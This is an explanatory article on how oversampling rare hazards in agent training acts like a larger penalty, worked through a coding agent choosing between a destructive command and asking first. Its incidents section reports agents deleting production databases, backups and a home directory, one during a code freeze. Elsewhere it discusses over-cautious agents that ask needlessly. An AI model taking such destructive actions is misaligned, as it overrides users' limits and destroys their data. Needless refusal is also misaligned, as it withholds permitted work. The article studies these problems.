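# Oversampling Rare Hazards in Agent Training and the Costs It Implies

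## What is hazard oversampling, and what is in dispute?

Hazard oversampling means training an AI agent on dangerous situations much more often than it will meet them in real use. A hazard is a situation in which an ordinary-looking action would cause serious harm, such as a bend in the road with ice that the driver cannot see, or a routine clean-up command pointed at the only copy of a company's records. These hazards are so rare that an agent trained on a representative sample of its future work would learn little from them, so developers add more.

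Unless developers scale down the influence of the extra hazards, the agent learns from a world more dangerous than the real one and behaves much as if someone had raised the penalty for causing harm. The dispute is over whether this effect is a distortion to remove or a reasonable way to teach an agent that some mistakes are far worse than others.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a beginners' guide, describes it as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the true state of the world, and picks an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well or badly things are going. The agents discussed here act mostly by using software tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent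 autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents.

The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. In a language-model agent the policy is the neural network itself, which gives every possible next action a probability. One run from start to finish is an episode, also known as a trajectory or rollout; for a coding agent that might be one task, with all the commands it ran and the replies it got. The rewards of an episode add up to its return. Since both the policy and the world involve chance, the same agent can get a good return on one episode and a terrible one on the next, and the quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected return, the average over all possible episodes with each counted according to its probability:

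J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

Here π is the policy, τ is an episode and R(τ) is its return. The probability P(τ | π) depends partly on the agent's choices and partly on the environment, including how often each starting situation comes up. In training, the developers control the environment. If they make a dangerous start more common, J changes even though the rewards stay the same.

Nobody can add up every possible episode, so in practice the developers run a batch of them and estimate from those which way to adjust the network. This is a policy-gradient update. OpenAI's *Part 3* derives it from the aim of maximising expected return, and in its simplest form the adjustment is

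(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) · R(τᵢ)

for N episodes, where aᵢₜ is the action the agent took at step t of episode i and sᵢₜ the situation it was in. The ∇ log π term is the direction of change in the network that would make that action more likely, and the return multiplies it. Actions from high-return episodes therefore gain probability. Most methods first subtract a baseline, roughly the return one would have expected anyway, so that actions with worse results than expected lose probability. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of lecture notes, describes the estimate as unbiased but usually high in variance: correct on average, and often well off in any particular batch. One reason is that the return of a whole episode attaches to every action in it, including those that had nothing to do with the result.

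### A coding agent and a destructive command

Most of the recent accidents come from coding. Prisma, which makes tools for working with databases, traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that change a database's structure. One of its own commands wipes the database. Prisma meant it for developers who want to start from scratch, and older versions of the software suggested it whenever the database was in a state they could not handle. The command looks the same on a test database, where wiping the data is normal, as on the live one, where it is a catastrophe.

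Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the founder of the small software firm PocketOS, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single call in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. These reports show that the hazard is real, but not how often it occurs, because successful clean-ups don't make the news.

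In a simplified version of the problem, a coding agent reaches a point where one command would finish the job. The command is usually harmless but sometimes permanently destroys data. The agent can run the command or ask the user first. Asking carries a penalty of 1, in whatever units the developers use for the user's time and patience. Running the command carries no penalty if the situation is harmless, but in a hazard the penalty is 50 more than the penalty for asking.

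| | Harmless situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Run the command | 0 | 51 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

The reward is the negative of the cost. The 50 is the stated penalty, which is the loss the designers wrote into the reward for causing harm, relative to the cost of being careful.

The choice is hard because the agent often cannot tell which column it is in. The name of a database, for example, may fit a scratch copy as well as the live one. An observation that fits both a hazard and a harmless situation is an ambiguous cue. If the name always ended in "production" when the data mattered, the agent could learn to ask in those cases and run the command in all others, and there would be much less to dispute.

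Suppose the hazard turns up in 1 of every 10,000 episodes in real use. This figure and the costs are invented. For a sense of scale, Anthropic had its model Claude grade almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. That category includes actions like emailing a customer, so destructive actions must be much rarer.

### Why rare hazards teach so little

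If hazards occur in 1 in 10,000 episodes, a training run of 50,000 episodes contains five on average. By chance, about one run in eight would contain two or fewer, and roughly as many would contain eight or more, so two teams with identical methods could get quite different lessons about the same danger. Each hazard is informative only if the agent happens to run the command. If it asks first, the user says no, nothing breaks, and the episode looks like any other in which the agent received a penalty of 1 for asking.

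The timing of the updates makes this worse. If each batch holds 500 episodes, around 95 of the 100 updates in the run will contain no hazard. In those batches, running the command carries no penalty and asking carries a penalty of 1, so each update favours running it. In the few batches with a hazard, one enormous penalty shifts the update the other way. The updates may well be right on average, but a run this short has very little chance of averaging them out.

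Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, long before language-model agents existed. They considered failures that occur independently of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. With a failure probability of 0.001 per step, they needed about 2,300 steps for a 90% chance of seeing one. By the same arithmetic, a 90% chance of seeing a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes requires about 23,000 episodes.

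Running more episodes helps somewhat with rare hazards. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on an open-weight model built for coding and agentic work, which generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If those rollouts had been a fair sample of real use, a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would have come up about 10,000 times. They were not a fair sample, because the developers had filtered several million tasks down to nearly one million of the hardest. There are also many ways to destroy something valuable, and a particular one that occurs once in ten million episodes would still appear only about ten times.

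### Enrichment and importance weights

Instead of waiting for hazards to occur, developers can add them to training. A situation's deployment frequency is how often it occurs when the agent is in real use, and its training frequency is how often it occurs in the training mix. Enrichment means making the training frequency of hazards higher than their deployment frequency. In the coding example, the developers raise the hazard's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so 50,000 episodes contain about 5,000 hazards instead of about five. Large shares of safety cases are common in practice. For example, *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, used a set of 2,353 cases, of which 2,000 were harmful.

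The fourth term is the importance weight, which is the deployment frequency divided by the training frequency. It scales how much each sample counts in learning. For the hazard it is 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001, so each hazardous episode has a thousandth of its normal influence. For the harmless version it is 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. After weighting, the 5,000 hazardous episodes count as five and the 45,000 harmless ones count as 49,995. This restores the deployment proportions, but the agent still learns from 5,000 separate experiences of the hazard, which makes learning much steadier.

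Frank and colleagues used exactly this ratio. In their larger experiment, a simulated agent had to build and maintain a telecommunications network between ten North American cities, where a broken link could leave traffic undelivered at great expense. At the true rate, each link failed about once in 1,460 days. Their algorithm adjusted the simulator's failure rate as it ran and settled on about one failure every 54 days, with weights to compensate. Its estimate of the network's performance converged quickly. The standard method needed longer runs to reach the same value, and its estimates varied widely before then.

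The two methods reached the same answer in the end, so the extra failures had changed only the speed of learning. The test conditions were favorable, though. The researchers were evaluating a fixed policy rather than training a new one, could set the simulator's failure rate at will, and knew the true rate. They suggested that true rates could also be learned from data but expected this to be difficult in practice, as it surely is for a coding agent running on thousands of strangers' machines.

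### Two readings of the extra hazards

A developer who sees that one in ten episodes in the coding agent's training mix contains the hazard might ask what that rate is for.

The oversampling could be a sampling aid. The agent has to see hazards to learn about them, and 1 in 10 is just a convenient rate. The reward already accounts for the harm through its penalty of 50. In the agent's real work, hazards will occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the best policy is the one that does best at that rate. On this reading, the developer should apply the importance weights, because any effect of the oversampling on the objective is an error.

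The 1 in 10 could instead express how much worse some errors are than others. Perhaps the 50 was a rough guess, and nobody on the team believes that wiping out a customer's records is only fifty times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. By devoting a tenth of training to the hazard, the developer would have put some of that judgement into the mix. Extra samples can do this because, under conditions that hold fairly often, they affect the policy as a higher penalty would. If the developer meant the mix this way, applying the weights would remove part of the specification.

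Both intentions produce the same training set, with one hazard in ten. Unless someone wrote down the reason, a colleague who inherits the file cannot tell whether the weights are missing by mistake or by design. The original developer may not have decided between the two, since it is easy to keep adding hazards until the agent stops destroying things in tests.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied training schedules that favour the situations from which an agent has most to learn. Their example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. Too much ice in training risks making the car overly pessimistic, so that it drives slowly even in fair weather because it has learned that ice is common. Training with ice only at its true frequency removes that bias,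 but may produce a car that does well on average and cannot drive safely on ice. They also found that, as long as training covers every situation that deployment does, changing the frequencies can alter the best policy only where the agent's observations leave it unsure which situation it is in. Extra ice in training would therefore not change the best policy for a car that can always tell whether the road is icy.

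For the coding agent, asking about everything is the equivalent of driving slowly in fair weather. The example gives each question a fixed cost of 1 and assumes the user always answers correctly, which real users don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. Those prompts came from the product's permission settings rather than an over-cautious policy, but people tire of both. An agent that asks too often may therefore make its user less attentive when a question is serious.

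Models do sometimes become more cautious during training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the training mix for one of the model's two teachers. During reinforcement learning, that teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage of training undid much of this. Many other things change during a reinforcement learning run, so the mix may not have caused the shift.

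An agent can also make the opposite mistake. It learns, correctly, that the command is nearly always fine, and one day runs it on the live database. This failure is harder to catch before release. Ordinary testing reveals needless questions within minutes, but a test on 50,000 tasks drawn from real use would contain about five hazards, as few as the training run would have had without enrichment.

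## Why does sampling a hazard more often act like raising its cost?

The expected cost of a mistake is its probability multiplied by the damage it does, so doubling either one doubles the expected cost. Sampling a hazard more often raises the probability, and a larger penalty raises the damage. The full argument also has to account for the fact that an agent in training observes only episodes and rewards, not the probability or the damage. Researchers first worked it out for classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, and it carries over to agents with little change.

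### The threshold for asking

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, started from a cost matrix, a table like the one for the coding agent, with a row for each decision and a column for each true situation. The best decision has the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

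Let p be the probability that the coding agent faces a hazard, given everything it can observe. Running the command costs 51p on average and asking costs 1, so running is better when p is below 1/51. For any table with two decisions and two situations, the threshold is

p* = (ask − run, if harmless) / [(ask − run, if harmless) + (run − ask, if hazard)]

which here gives (1 − 0) / [(1 − 0) + (51 − 1)], or 1/51. The result is neater in odds, meaning the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. The agent should run the command when the odds are below 1/50, which is the cost of asking divided by the stated penalty.

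Adding the same amount to all four entries in the table doesn't affect the decision, because the agent incurs it whatever it does. Multiplying all four by a positive constant only changes the unit. That leaves two free numbers, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two differences, 1 and 50. Developers who want a more cautious agent can therefore multiply the penalty for harm by ten or divide the penalty for asking by ten. Either change gives the same best policy.

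A cost table can be wrong as accounting and still lead to the right decisions. Elkan criticised the costs supplied with a well-known set of German loan data, which are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Rejecting an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so both rejections should have the same cost. A consistent table would have 0 for both rejections, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. The two tables give different totals, but rejection has the lower expected cost in both once the odds of default exceed 1 to 5. This is because, for each type of applicant, the two tables have the same difference in cost between lending and rejecting. Enrichment also changes the totals, so this matters below.

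### What enrichment does to the odds

Costs set the threshold. The training mix affects the other side of the comparison, the odds themselves.

Elkan's Theorem 2 gives the new probability of a category when its base rate changes, the base rate being its share of the whole population. The theorem assumes that nothing else changes. Hazards in training must look like hazards in deployment, and harmless situations must look like harmless situations. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after seeing a cue are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more often the cue occurs in hazards than in harmless situations. Enrichment changes the odds before the cue and leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so

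odds of a hazard in training, given the cue = k × odds of a hazard in deployment, given the cue

where k, the odds multiplier, is the overall odds of a hazard in training divided by its overall odds in deployment. For the coding agent the training odds are 1 to 9 and the deployment odds are 1 to 9,999, so k is 1,111. Elkan wrote the theorem in probabilities, with b for the old base rate and b′ for the new one:

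p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This is the same statement, though the multiplication is harder to see.

Suppose a database is called "main", a name that occurs in half of all hazards and in 5% of harmless situations. A million episodes of real use contain 100 hazards, 50 of them with this name, and 999,900 harmless situations, 49,995 of them with this name. The odds that a database called "main" is a hazard are therefore 50 to 49,995, or about 1 in 1,000. A million training episodes contain 100,000 hazards, so the name occurs in 50,000 hazards and 45,000 harmless situations. The odds are then about 1.11, which is 1,111 times higher. An agent that correctly learns the training odds will treat a database called "main" as more likely than not to be irreplaceable.

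Theorem 1 answers a practical question: how far must someone change the mix to get a desired threshold? Many learning methods try to make as few errors as possible, which amounts to a threshold of one half. To make a learner with threshold p₀ behave as though its threshold were p*, Elkan showed that one should multiply the number of negative examples, here the harmless ones, by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

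With p* at 1/51 and p₀ at 1/2, the factor is 1/50. Suppose a group of similar-looking episodes has 20 hazards and 1,000 harmless cases, so the share of hazards is 1/51, exactly the agent's threshold. Keeping only one harmless case in 50 leaves 20 of each, which is exactly the threshold for a learner that counts every error equally. Elkan changed the number of common examples because the rare ones are usually too valuable to throw away. Multiplying the number of hazards by 50 would produce the same balance.

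Volk and Singer (2021), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems*, keep the number of examples the same and use Elkan's factor in a neural network's loss function to multiply the error on each negative example. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives a version of the formula for more than two categories, which multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A training mix with several kinds of hazard therefore has several multipliers, and an agent might become far more wary of deleting databases than of leaking passwords simply because its developers found deletions easier to stage.

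Enrichment works like Theorem 1 in reverse. The developers of the coding agent kept its threshold at odds of 1/50 but multiplied the hazard's odds in training by 1,111, so the agent runs the command only when the true odds are below 1/55,550. Developers who trained at deployment frequencies would need a penalty of 55,550 to get the same behaviour. This implied penalty is k times the stated penalty.

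### A result that does not need correct probabilities

Theorem 2 concerns true probabilities, but learners often estimate probabilities poorly. A more general result doesn't require the learner to estimate them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, 2003) calls it the translation theorem, and *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008) presents it as a folk theorem.

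Suppose examples come from a distribution D. Each has an observation x, a correct label y and a cost c for getting it wrong. Define a second distribution D̂ by multiplying each example's probability by its cost and dividing by the average cost:

D̂(x, y, c) = D(x, y, c) × c / E[c]

The theorem says that for any classifier h,

error rate of h under D̂ = expected cost of h under D / E[c]

The proof starts from the error rate under D̂, which is the sum of D̂(x, y, c) over the examples that h gets wrong. Substituting the definition of D̂ turns this into the sum of D(x, y, c) × c over the same examples, divided by E[c]. The sum before division is h's expected cost under D. Since E[c] does not depend on h, the classifier with the lowest error rate under D̂ also has the lowest expected cost under D. The proof does not require h to be a good classifier or to estimate anything correctly.

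For the coding agent, the correct label in a hazard is "ask", and a mistake is penalized 50 more than the right choice. In a harmless situation the correct label is "run", and the penalty for a mistake is 1. Multiplying the deployment odds of 1 to 9,999 by these penalties gives 50 to 9,999, so hazards make up about one example in 200 under D̂. A learner that weights all mistakes equally on that mix would behave exactly as the stated penalty requires, so a penalty of 50 has the same effect as increasing hazards from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The developers increased hazards to 1 in 10 and also kept the penalty.

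The theorem also works in reverse. Any training mix that covers every situation in deployment is D̂ for some set of costs, even if nobody intended them. Each situation's cost is proportional to its training frequency divided by its deployment frequency.

The most direct way to get from D to D̂ is to leave the data alone and multiply each example's loss by its cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses this method to train a system that passes some decisions to human experts. The method requires a learning algorithm that accepts weights.

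Sampling with replacement works with any algorithm. It draws examples with probability proportional to their cost and may draw the same one many times. If five of 50,000 episodes contain hazards, 50,000 draws would include each of the five about 50 times. Fifty copies of an episode contain no more information than one, and a flexible learner may memorise the details of those five episodes instead of learning what hazards have in common.

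Rejection sampling avoids the copies by going through the data once and keeping each example with a probability proportional to its cost. Here it would keep all five hazards and roughly 1,000 harmless episodes, about one in 50. Each draw discards most of the data, so Zadrozny and colleagues repeated the draw many times, trained a classifier on each small set and averaged the classifiers' predictions, a method they called costing. On two public datasets, it predicted well and needed far less computation than the alternatives.

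Unlike these methods, enriching an agent's training usually adds new hazards, but the balance changes in the same way.

Maloof (2003), in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal*, tested whether changing the sample has the same effect as moving the threshold. The task was to find rooftops in aerial images, where only 781 of 17,829 candidate shapes were roofs. Maloof trained some classifiers on sets with more and more copies of the roofs, and others on sets with fewer and fewer of the non-roofs. A third method left the training data unchanged and moved the threshold. For each method, Maloof plotted the share of roofs found against the false-alarm rate.

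With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the curves were almost identical. Removing non-roofs raised the share of roofs found from 59% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 8% to 73%. Copying roofs covered a shorter stretch of the same curve, with the share of roofs found rising from 74% to 85% and false alarms from 16% to 29%. Elkan's analysis explains the close match. A Bayesian classifier learns what each category looks like separately, so changing the mix alters only its estimate of how common each category is. The curves for C5.0, which builds decision trees, were similar but not as close. Elkan had noted that standard methods for pruning such trees are highly sensitive to the balance of the data. The theorem guarantees that two objectives have the same best solution, but a learner may reach a different solution for each.

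### From classifiers to agents

An agent's training data depends on its own behaviour, unlike a fixed set of aerial images. The derivation survives this difference. Enrichment changes how often each starting situation comes up, but not the probability of what follows from it under a given policy. Expected return in training is therefore

J_train(π) = Σ P_train(τ | π) · R(τ) = Σ P_deploy(τ | π) · f(τ) · R(τ)

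where f(τ) is the training frequency of the episode's situation divided by its deployment frequency, the inverse of the importance weight. Training on the enriched mix has the same objective as training at deployment frequencies with every return multiplied by f. This is exact for every policy, however long the episodes are. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a similar identity for algorithms that replay some stored experiences more often than others.

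For the coding agent, f is 1,000 in a hazard and about 0.9 in a harmless situation. In terms of deployment frequencies, its table of costs has become:

| | Harmless situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Run the command | 0 | 51,000 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 1,000 |

Enrichment multiplies every cost in the hazard column, including the cost of asking, which is now 1,000. This doesn't discourage the agent from asking in a hazard, because every action there costs at least 1,000. As with the German loans, only the differences within each column affect the choice. Running instead of asking costs 50,000 more in a hazard and saves 0.9 in a harmless situation. The ratio of these two differences is 55,550, which is again the implied penalty.

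Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, showed that differences between actions are what matters in longer tasks too. They broke a reinforcement learning problem into one classification problem per step. The cost of an action is the reward lost by taking it instead of the best action, assuming the best possible behaviour from then on. A policy's total shortfall is the sum of these losses over all steps. For the coding agent, the difference of 50 would therefore have to include all later consequences of the command, such as the hours someone spends restoring a backup.

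Some algorithms build these differences in. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a method that trains a classifier to pick actions and weights each error by the gap in value between the best action and the chosen one. Training therefore prioritizes accuracy where a wrong choice loses a lot of value over accuracy where the actions are about equally good. Multiplying the gap in hazards by 1,000 shifts that priority toward hazards. Langford and Zadrozny warned against concluding that reinforcement learning is just classification, because an agent still has to work out which of its past actions caused a later reward.

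### When the multiplier changes the choice

The rule for the coding agent now follows in a few steps. Let A be the cost of asking, L the stated penalty and h the probability of a hazard in training, given the cue. Running costs (L + A)h on average and asking costs A. Running is better if

(L + A)h < A

Subtracting Ah from both sides gives Lh < A(1 − h), and dividing by L(1 − h) gives h / (1 − h) < A / L. The left side is the odds of a hazard in training, which Theorem 2 says are k times the true odds. So the agent should run the command if

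k × true odds of a hazard < cost of asking / stated penalty

Multiplying k by ten has the same effect as multiplying L by ten. An agent trained at deployment frequencies has k equal to 1. The next table compares this agent with the one trained on the enriched mix, for cues of different strength. Both agents run the command if the odds they learned are below 1/50.

| Cue | True odds | Odds in enriched training | Choice without enrichment | Choice with enrichment |
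|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs only in harmless situations | 0 | 0 | Run | Run |
| 100 times more common in harmless situations | 1/999,900 | 1/900 | Run | Run |
| 10 times more common in hazards | 1/1,000 | 1.11 | Run | Ask |
| 1,000 times more common in hazards | 1/10 | 111 | Ask | Ask |
| Occurs only in hazards | Infinite | Infinite | Ask | Ask |

If the cue shows for certain whether the hazard is present, the true odds are zero or infinite, and multiplying them by k = 1,111 doesn't change them. Oversampling can therefore change the choice only if the cue is ambiguous and the true odds lie between 1/55,550 and 1/50. A smaller k would narrow that range.

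This reasoning underlies Jiang and colleagues' finding about the icy road. They wrote a policy's value, given what the agent has observed so far, as a sum over the possible hidden conditions. Each term multiplies the condition's base rate by the probability of those observations under that condition and by the policy's value there. If the observations rule out every condition but one, all the other terms are zero and the base rates no longer affect the decision. They also counted a condition as unresolved when finding out would take too much effort. A coding agent that can easily list a database's contents before wiping it has fewer ambiguous cues than one that sees only the database's name.

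A small k can matter if the odds are already close to the threshold. In one of their experiments, an agent passed through up to eight rooms and then had to eat an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct 70% of the time, with a reward of 3, and the banana was correct the rest of the time, with a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana averages 3.0, and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. The apple becomes the better choice only if its odds of being correct exceed 10 to 3. Its actual odds are 7 to 3, so a training mix that multiplied them by a little over 1.4 would reverse the best policy. When the training schedule could vary which fruit was correct, it reversed the best choice repeatedly, and its agent did worst. When the researchers kept the apple correct 70% of the time and let the schedule vary only the rooms, the agent did better and settled on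 the banana.

### The same product in signal detection and economics

Psychologists know this rule from signal detection theory, which models how an observer decides whether a noisy observation is a target or something harmless that resembles one. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, cycling in the rain is a miss, and both have costs. Counting the loss from each mistake relative to the right choice, the best policy is to respond "target" when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

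[P(no target) / P(target)] × [loss from a false alarm / loss from a miss]

The best policy depends on base rates and losses only through their product. For the coding agent at deployment frequencies, the product is 9,999 × 1/50, or about 200, so it should ask only when the evidence is at least 200 times more typical of hazards than of harmless situations. After enrichment the product is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so the agent asks even when the evidence is five times more typical of harmless situations.

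The theory also separates the observer's willingness to respond "target" from the ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. In its standard model, the evidence follows one of two bell curves of equal width, and d′ measures this ability as the distance between their centres in standard deviations. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the cutoff that maximises correct answers as the logarithm of the odds against a target, divided by d′. Accounting for losses adds the logarithm of their ratio to the log odds, so a tenfold change in the base-rate odds moves the cutoff as far as a tenfold change in the ratio of losses. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* applies the model to monkeys in a task where one answer brought a larger reward. Unequal rewards shift the cutoff so that more of the evidence falls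 on the side of the more rewarded answer.

Adding thousands of new hazards to an agent's training may teach it to recognise danger better, which raises d′, and also moves the cutoff toward asking. Importance weights are meant to undo only the shift in the cutoff. Maloof's curves show that moving the cutoff alone made the classifier find more roofs but also raise more false alarms.

Economists encounter the same product of probability and value when they try to infer beliefs from choices. Suppose someone pays a great deal for flood insurance. They may think a flood is likely, or money may be worth more to them after a flood. Economists call the second possibility state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Expected utility is the sum of probability times value across states, so doubling the probability of a flood relative to no flood and halving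 the value of every outcome in a flood leaves every choice the same. In his 1954 theory, Leonard Savage could derive a person's probabilities from their choices only because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

The coding agent presents the same difficulty. One agent may have learned that hazards occur in 1 in 10 episodes and cost 50, and another that they occur in 1 in 10,000 and cost 55,550. Both will make the same choice for every cue, so a tester can't tell them apart by watching them run commands and ask questions.

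Someone who knows the training weights can separate the two factors if the model reports probabilities. The formula in *Misaligned by Design* divides each reported probability by the weight on that category, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the database called "main", a model trained on the enriched mix should put the chance of a hazard at about 53%. Dividing by the weights, 1,000 for a hazard and 0.9 for no hazard, and rescaling gives the true figure of 0.1%. But an agent that only runs commands or asks questions reports no such probability, and a tester who has never seen the training mix does not know the weights.

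## When does enrichment count the same danger twice?

Double counting means enriching hazards without correction when the stated penalty already expresses their full severity. Let L be the stated penalty, k the odds multiplier, and S the penalty the designers would settle on if they thought carefully about how bad the harm is. Without correction the implied penalty is k × L, so the agent overrates the harm by a factor of

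k × L / S

If the designers set the penalty correctly, L equals S and the factor is k. "Double" is too mild a word because the second count multiplies the first.

If L is too small, enrichment can compensate, and the agent behaves as it should when k equals S / L. Whether a given training mix is a mistake or a correction can therefore depend on the reward.

### What the mistake costs

In the enriched mix, where one episode in ten is a hazard, k is 1,111 and the coding agent's stated penalty of 50 becomes an implied penalty of 55,550. Suppose the agent sees no sign of danger or safety. In training, it loses an average of 51 × 0.1, or 5.1, by running the command and 1 by asking, so it learns to ask every time.

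Over 10,000 real tasks, the agent trained on the enriched mix loses 10,000 by asking questions. An agent that never asked would meet one hazard on average, for a loss of 51. If 50 was the right penalty, the enriched mix has produced an agent that loses almost 200 times as much as one that never asks.

The change can be abrupt. With no cue, an ideal learner runs the command as long as hazards make up less than 1 in 51 training episodes, or just under 2%, and asks every time above that. Developers who add hazards a few at a time might see no effect on such tasks until the mix passes that threshold.

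A penalty of 55,550 could be reasonable. If a question takes half a minute of the user's time, a penalty of 50 for wiping a database is equivalent to 25 minutes of work, and a penalty of 55,550 to about 463 hours. If the database is a firm's only copy of its records, 463 hours may well be closer to the true loss. For an agent without cues, asking every time is the better policy whenever the true penalty exceeds 9,999, or about 83 hours of work. But nobody chose 55,550. It resulted from a penalty that one person wrote down and a hazard rate that someone else may have picked for convenience.

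Now suppose the reward treats harm as an ordinary failure. Many coding tasks give 1 point if the work passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, so wiping a database scores no worse than leaving a bug. In the example, this corresponds to a stated penalty of 1. Developers who want the agent to behave as if the penalty were 50 can include hazards more often in training, and by the translation theorem they need them in about 0.5% of episodes.

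| Stated penalty | Hazards in training | Implied penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,111 |
| 50 | 10% | 55,550 |

The first two rows have the same best policy, provided the training method responds to the size of the penalty, which not all methods do. A run of 50,000 episodes would contain about five hazards in the first case and 250 in the second. The third row shows that a heavily enriched mix can make the agent overrate the harm even when the reward is mild, by a factor of 22 if 50 was the intended penalty.

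### Checking whether a reward is already severe

Everything so far depends on S, which isn't written in any file. People find it hard to name such a number directly, but they can often say whether they would accept a particular gamble. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test for rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail to apply the test.

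The test compares three trips: the car stays parked, it crashes halfway, or it arrives safely. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash, yet seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. The next step is to find the mixture of safe arrivals and crashes whose average score equals that of staying parked. If p is the share of safe arrivals in this mixture,

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

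A car that crashes less often than this scores better on the road than in the garage. Knox and colleagues converted each result into kilometres per crash and compared it with American accident figures. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score better than a parked one. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

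For these rewards, enriching dangerous situations would correct penalties that are too low. The implied penalty is k times the stated one, so even the strictest reward would need a k of roughly 2,000 to reach the standard of the drunk teenager.

Rewards of this kind are still in use. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that gives 100 points for arriving and −50 for a collision. If we count only those two terms and score a parked car at zero, driving breaks even with staying parked at two crashes per safe arrival. The reward's other terms, such as smoothness and distance, would shift that figure.

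The same test works for the coding agent, where asking the user is the equivalent of staying parked. With a stated penalty of 50, running the command and asking have the same average penalty if one run in 51 destroys data. The team can therefore ask whether it would accept one wiped database for every 50 questions it spares its users. It probably would not. Suppose it would accept one for every 5,000 questions, which take up about 42 hours of users' time. Then S is 5,000. Full correction would restore the stated penalty, which is too low by a factor of 100, while no correction would leave the enriched mix's implied penalty of 55,550, which is too high by a factor of 11.

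*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) makes this kind of questioning systematic. Its method asks a person to compare pairs of invented outcomes, and each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights. The algorithm picks the pairs that split the remaining range most evenly. With only two outcomes to weigh, four answers can narrow a ratio somewhere between 1 and 100,000 to about a factor of two, if each answer halves the range on a logarithmic scale. The paper is theoretical, and real people answer less consistently than its method assumes.

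Another tool, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of outcomes. Distributions are the right comparison for rare hazards, where the choice is between a certain small loss and a tiny chance of a large one. The measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes, and few people have firm intuitions about chances of 1 in 10,000.

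A reward can also count a harm twice before anyone changes the training mix. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which cover damage to the car. Deleting either penalty would leave something out, since collisions also hurt people and hard driving also wears out the car. They propose taking repair costs out of the collision penalty and keeping the rest. A coding reward has the same overlap if it penalises both deleting data and failing tests, and the tests fail because the data is gone. The stated penalty in the formula has to be the sum of all the terms that penalise the same harm.

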